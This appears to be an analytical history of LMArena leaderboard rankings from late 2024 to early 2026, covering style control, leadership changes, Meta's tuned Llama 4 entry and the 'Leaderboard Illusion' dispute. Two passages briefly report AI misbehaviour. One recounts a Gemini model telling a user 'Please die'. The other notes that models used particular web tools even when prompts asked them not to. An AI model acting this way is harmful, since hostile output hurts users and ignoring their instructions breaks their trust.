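| 24 January 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 and o1 |

OpenAI's and DeepSeek's reasoning models did better when LMArena corrected for style. If the correction is fair, users liked the substance of these models' answers more than the uncorrected ranking suggests.

### Critics question the ranking

On 5 September 2024, TechCrunch ran an article by Kyle Wiggers under a headline that called the AI industry "obsessed" with the Arena and questioned whether it was the best benchmark. In November, VentureBeat's *Google Gemini unexpectedly surges to No. 1 over OpenAI* also questioned the benchmark, mainly on the evidence that Gemini-Exp-1114 fell from joint first to fourth with style control. It argued that developers could climb the ranking by polishing superficial features, and that the industry's reliance on such rankings rewarded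 developers for neglecting safety and practical usefulness.

The drop to fourth is good evidence that style helped this model. But the November GPT-4o and Gemini-Exp-1206 led both rankings, so the drop doesn't show that style decided first place in general.

VentureBeat also cited a conversation in which Gemini had told a user "Please die". It first attributed the remark to Gemini-Exp-1114, then corrected the article to say that an earlier Gemini model had produced it. The leaderboard can still miss safety problems, because users vote only on the answers they see, and a harmful answer that appears once in many thousands of conversations would barely affect a score.

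In December 2024 LMArena opened a separate ranking for web programming, which gives stronger evidence that first place on the text leaderboard did not mean a model was best at everything. Users compare working web pages built by two models. When Willison recorded the scores on 16 December, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 1213, and Gemini-Exp-1206, which had led the text leaderboard ten days earlier, was second with 1017. The 196-point gap implies that Claude would win 76% of their battles, a far bigger advantage than any leader had on the text leaderboard in this period. The test was narrow, however. Willison found that it really tested the use of a particular set of web tools, which both models used even when the prompt asked them not to.

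Benj Edwards of Ars Technica had defended the Arena's approach in July, in a passage that Willison also quotes. Edwards thought that conventional benchmarks were not necessarily scientifically sound and failed to convey what using a model is like. He considered side-by-side voting a better way to judge new models because it measured that experience directly. His defence is compatible with VentureBeat's criticism, since the votes can be a good measure of which answers people like and still miss much of what matters when a company or a programmer chooses a model.

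Latent Space's *In the Arena*, an autumn 2024 podcast interview with two of the Arena's leaders, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, is the closest thing to a reply from the team, though it did not answer TechCrunch directly. The interview covered style control as a way to adjust for human bias, and the case for replacing fixed tests with continuous voting.

### Grok 3 passes 1400

xAI's Grok 2 had entered the top ten in August 2024. In mid-November it was the highest-ranked model from any company other than OpenAI and Google, though still outside the top five. Three months later xAI was first. An early version of Grok 3, which xAI had tested under the code name "chocolate", scored 1402 (+7/−6) on 7,829 votes, according to Singh (2025), in *Grok-3 (codename “chocolate”) is now #1 in Chatbot Arena*. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking had 1385 and GPT-4o 1377.

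The lower end of Grok 3's confidence interval was 1396, 11 points above Gemini's score. Users had been voting on Gemini for about four weeks, so its interval was probably too narrow to overlap with Grok 3's. Grok 3 therefore held first place alone, and Singh reported that it also ranked first in every category.

Grok 3 led Gemini by 17 points, the same margin by which GPT-4o had led in August. It would win about 52% of its battles against Gemini, 54% against GPT-4o and 57% against o1. Singh called the result historic and a "massive leap", largely because Grok 3 was the first model to score above 1400, though that mark has no special meaning.

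Elon Musk, whose company xAI had risen quickly, said in Capacity Media's *Grok 3 shatters AI benchmarks as Musk's xAI takes aim at OpenAI* that to know which company will win, one should look at how fast its rate of innovation is changing. Seitz (2025) instead wrote in *The AI Arms Race* that the leading models were converging in quality, which fits the small margins between them, and that companies would therefore have to compete on user experience and applications.

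As with GPT-4o in May 2024, the announcement came before Grok 3 appeared on the public leaderboard. Singh took the figures from the Arena's X account and noted that the website did not yet list the model.

### GPT-4.5 shares first place

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model so far, at the end of February 2025, and LMArena added it to the leaderboard on 3 March. Sharma (2025) reported in *GPT 4.5 Becomes #1 on Chatbot Arena!* that the model had taken first place with just over 3,200 votes, and called its lead substantial.

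Neowin's *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 dominates multiple categories on Chatbot Arena* reported that GPT-4.5 tied for first overall with a newer version of Grok 3, which joined the leaderboard at the same time. The two also tied in coding, mathematics, creative writing, instruction following and longer queries.

Sharma based the claim of a substantial lead partly on a chart showing that GPT-4.5 won an average of 56% of its battles against the other models. A model can have that average and still win only half its battles against its closest rival. Sharma also called the confidence interval relatively tight, but with 3,200 votes it would have been about ±10 points, wider than Grok 3's had been in February.

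GPT-4.5 led the style-controlled ranking and was clearly ahead in multi-turn conversations.

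## Gemini 2.5 Pro and its challengers: March to December 2025

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place from Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 in March 2025 and held it through two updates until August, when OpenAI's GPT-5 overtook it. By mid-October, Gemini 2.5 Pro had returned to first place, which it shared with three other models. In November, new models from xAI and then Google took first place on consecutive days.

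| Date | Leader | Developer | Score | Margin over runner-up | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March version | Google | 1439 (in April) | About 40 (Grok 3 and GPT-4.5) | 56% |
| 6 May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, May version | Google | 1446 | – | – |
| 5 June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, June version | Google | 1470 | – | – |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | – | – | – |
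| By mid-October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, June version | Google | 1451 | 5 (Claude Opus 4.1), shared | 51% |
| 17 November 2025 | Grok 4.1 Thinking | xAI | 1483 | 18 (Grok 4.1 without thinking) | 53% |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 1501 | About 18 (Grok 4.1 Thinking) | 53% |

### A lead of 40 points

Google had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro in battles under the name "nebula". *Gemini 2.5 Pro is Now #1 on Chatbot Arena with Impressive Jump* (Sharma, 2025) reported a 40-point lead over Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 and called it the largest jump in the leaderboard's history. Interconnects' *Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's second chance with AI* ranked the jump second, behind the one GPT-4 Turbo made when it overtook Claude 1.

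Neither claim fits the 2023 record. GPT-4 led Claude-v1 by 50 points that May, and GPT-4 Turbo later took first place from GPT-4, not from Claude. But Gemini's margin was probably the largest on the public list since then, and Interconnects was right that new leaders were usually barely ahead.

The lead shrank within days because OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which took second place on 27 March. *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5* gives Gemini 1437 points and the new GPT-4o 1406. In *25 posts tagged “chatbot-arena”*, Willison (2025) recorded a table on 17 April with Gemini at 1439 (+7/−5) after 9,013 votes and GPT-4o at 1407 (±6). With a 32-point lead, Gemini would win about 55% of their battles. The confidence intervals did not overlap, and Gemini also ranked first with style control, so long or heavily formatted answers don't explain its lead.

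Kavukcuoglu (2025) wrote in the first paragraph of Google's announcement, *Gemini 2.5*, that the model led LMArena "by a significant margin" and that this indicated a capable model with "high-quality style". Buntz (2025) gave the margin in the headline, *Google’s Gemini 2.5 Pro model tops LMArena by close to 40 points*.

Interconnects called the scores impressive but described the model as bland to chat with, and slow because it reasoned before answering even simple questions. Some users had similarly found GPT-4 Turbo disappointing in daily use while it led the Arena.

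Google released the May version two weeks before its I/O developer conference. Google's *Build rich, interactive web apps with an updated Gemini 2.5 Pro* reported that the new version led the separate web programming leaderboard with a score 147 points above its predecessor's, which implies a 70% win rate against it. On the text leaderboard, the score had risen only from 1439 in April to 1446, and some of that increase may come from refitting the scores. At the conference, Google's announcement *Gemini 2.5* called the model world-leading on both leaderboards.

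Google said the June version gained 24 points on the text leaderboard, reaching 1470, and 35 on the web leaderboard. It did not give the runner-up's score. Google also said it had responded to feedback by improving the model's style and structure, including how it formats answers. The formatting may have helped if the 1470 came from the plain ranking, but Google did not say which ranking it used.

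### Llama 4 Maverick

On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download, and advertised an Arena score of 1417. That score ranked second, 22 points below Gemini's that month. But it came from an unreleased version, which Meta described in its announcement as an experimental chat version. Users who compared the two noticed that the Arena version wrote much longer answers, full of emojis.

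LMArena responded within days with a statement, which Willison quotes, and released more than 2,000 of the model's battles so that people could read the answers. It said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". It also changed its policies to reinforce "fair, reproducible evaluations" and added the downloadable version to the Arena.

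The downloadable version entered in 32nd place. By mid-October it ranked 86th in LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview*, though many newer models had joined by then.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that tuning a version of Maverick to rank near the top had been "relatively easy". He argued that many such benchmarks are easy to game, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a great model despite its modest rank. Zuckerberg had an obvious interest in playing down a poor result, but the 30-place gap between two versions of Maverick supports his claim. A developer could also stay within the rules by tuning a model for voters and releasing that same version.

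### "The Leaderboard Illusion"

At the end of April, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused the Arena of favouring a few large companies in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They combined datasets covering two million battles, 243 models and 42 developers from January 2024 to April 2025. To find unreleased models, they also collected 5,800 battles themselves between January and March 2025 and recorded the models' responses about their identity.

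Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they had begun investigating after one of their own models seemed to appear in too few battles. LMArena answered point by point in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

**Private testing.** Singh and colleagues counted 27 unreleased models from Meta and 10 from Google in the Arena shortly before the Llama 4 release. Meta's total was 43 with the models on the leaderboard for questions about images. They found none from academic laboratories, and concluded that the Arena had an unstated policy of letting preferred companies test many variants.

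LMArena replied that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and applied to everyone. It said larger companies tested more models because they built more, and that it had helped Cohere itself test nine models since January, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI.

LMArena's rules were public, but it promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that developers may test several variants. This suggests the old rules did not make this clear, so a small laboratory could have read them without realising that testing several variants was allowed.

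A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best score, a practice called selective disclosure, benefits from luck as well as quality. Every score contains some random error, and the highest of several scores is likely to be one that the error raised. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but their figures are inconsistent. A summary in the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20.

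LMArena objected that these gains depended on the researchers' assumption about how much the variants' scores would vary. In its own simulation, which used real Arena data, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes and shrank towards zero as new votes came in.

A simple calculation supports LMArena's figure. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of about 5 points. If all the variants are equally good, the best score will on average be too high by:

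| Variants tested | Standard errors | Points, with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 |

If the model then collects another 3,000 votes after its release, the expected error falls by half.

Singh and colleagues also tested the strategy in the real Arena. They entered one Cohere model twice, and four other models ranked between the two copies. LMArena rightly attributed the difference to noise, but a company allowed to publish the higher score still benefits from that noise.

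The researchers then entered two variants of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059. Both scores had wide confidence intervals, but equally good models would rarely differ by 38 points by chance, so users probably did prefer the higher-scoring variant. LMArena considers this kind of selection desirable, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

Choosing the variant that voters prefer is desirable only if that variant is also better for other purposes. To test this, Singh and colleagues trained models on varying amounts of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. The experiment shows that training on Arena data can improve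 results on Arena-style questions without improving a model much in general, but it doesn't show how much a model would gain on the leaderboard.

**Unequal sampling.** On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in as many as 34% of battles, while the highest share for the small company Reka was 3.3%. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%. LMArena did not deny showing the strongest models more often, and explained that it also favoured new models because their scores needed votes (LMArena, 2025).

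The two sides also gave different figures for open models, apparently mainly because they defined the category differently. LMArena disputed a figure of 8.8% and said the correct share was 40.9%. The low figure covers only fully open-source models, which the paper puts at 8.9%. The paper separately counts models with downloadable weights but more restrictive terms, at 29.7%. The two categories total 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

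More battles make a model's score more precise but do not in themselves raise it. They help the developer by providing data, because a developer that runs its model on its own servers sees every prompt the model receives.

Singh and colleagues also found that the Arena had stopped showing 205 models, though its official list of retired models included only 47. Retiring models can make scores less reliable if too few battles connect old models with new ones. LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly.

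### What private testing could change

Picking the best scorer from several privately tested variants could decide a near tie by luck, but it can't account for the clearer leads. By LMArena's count, OpenAI and xAI had each tested roughly three to five models in early 2025. Picking the best of five equally good variants would have added about 4 points to Grok 3's score, which was 17 points ahead of the runner-up. Picking the best of Google's 10 would have added about 5 points to Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, which was 40 points ahead.

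The lead changes between Google and OpenAI in November 2024 are more doubtful, because Google's models twice tied with GPT-4o for first place. Singh and colleagues considered it unlikely that a company could top the list twice in a week without testing several variants at once. The scores were so close that a few points of luck could have determined whether Google tied for first or came second.

These estimates cover only random error. They don't measure how much a company had tuned its model to please voters, which is how Meta reached second place.

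Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every result permanently and to limit each company to, for example, three private variants at a time. LMArena instead planned to mark a score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes after release, and only if more than 10 models had been tested in parallel. On 18 September 2025, it introduced a broader rule. According to LMArena, any model that developers had tested anonymously now carries a "preliminary" tag until it receives enough votes after its release. The tag indicates that a score may change, but it doesn't show how many variants the company tried.

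### GPT-5 loses its lead

GPT-5, which OpenAI had tested under the name "summit", joined the text leaderboard in first place on 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released it. Android Central's *GPT-5 vs. Gemini 2.5 Pro* described GPT-5 as OpenAI's attempt to change its columnist's view, held for months, that Gemini was the better and more versatile reasoning model.

GPT-5 led for ten weeks or so at most. By mid-October it had dropped behind, as LMArena's list shows:

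| Rank | Model | Score | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1451 | 54,137 |
| 1 | Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 1446 | 21,340 |
| 1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 1445 | 6,312 |
| 1 | GPT-4.5 | 1441 | 14,644 |
| 2 | GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 1440 | 40,052 |
| 2 | o3 | 1439 | 51,331 |
| 2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1438 | 6,174 |
| 2 | GPT-5 (high reasoning setting) | 1437 | 23,629 |
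| 2 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 1437 | 33,354 |
| 3 | Qwen3-Max preview | 1434 | 18,121 |

The top ten models were within 17 points of each other. GPT-5 was 14 points behind Gemini and slightly below two OpenAI models from early 2025. GPT-4.5 scored only one point more than GPT-4o, but it shared first place while GPT-4o ranked second. This was because GPT-4.5 had far fewer votes, so its confidence interval was wider and still overlapped with Gemini's.

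The reason for GPT-5's fall is uncertain. Its first score came from votes cast before its release, as GPT-4o's had in May 2024, and GPT-4o's lead also shrank once the public could vote. In September, LMArena began removing votes from users with abnormal voting patterns, which may have shifted scores too.

Claude Opus 4.1 joined the leaderboard on 11 August, and its thinking version followed a week later. No Anthropic model is known to have held or shared first place since Claude 3 Opus in April 2024. The ranking method had since become more favourable to Claude models. Style control, which had helped them when LMSYS introduced it, was now the default, and the reweighting of July 2025 had made ties more common.

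GPT-5 was still first on the web programming list, with 1476 points to Claude Opus 4.1's 1472. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led the text leaderboard, had only 1402 points for web programming, so GPT-5 would win about 60% of their battles there.

### Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro

On 17 November xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking took first place with a score of 1483. The same model without thinking was second with 1465. xAI advertised a 31-point lead over the best model from another company.

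Google released Gemini 3 Pro the next day and announced a score of 1501, about 18 points above Grok's. Grok had led for one day, about as long as GPT-4o had led alone in November 2024. Both companies' launch scores must have come from anonymous battles before release. LMArena had introduced its preliminary tag for scores like these.

Gemini 3 Pro kept the lead through the end of the year, even after the year's two remaining major releases joined the text leaderboard: Claude Opus 4.5 on 26 November and GPT-5.2 in mid-December. Anthropic has since taken the lead with its Claude Opus 4.6 models, which joined in February 2026 and were still first in Arena's *March 2026* (2026).
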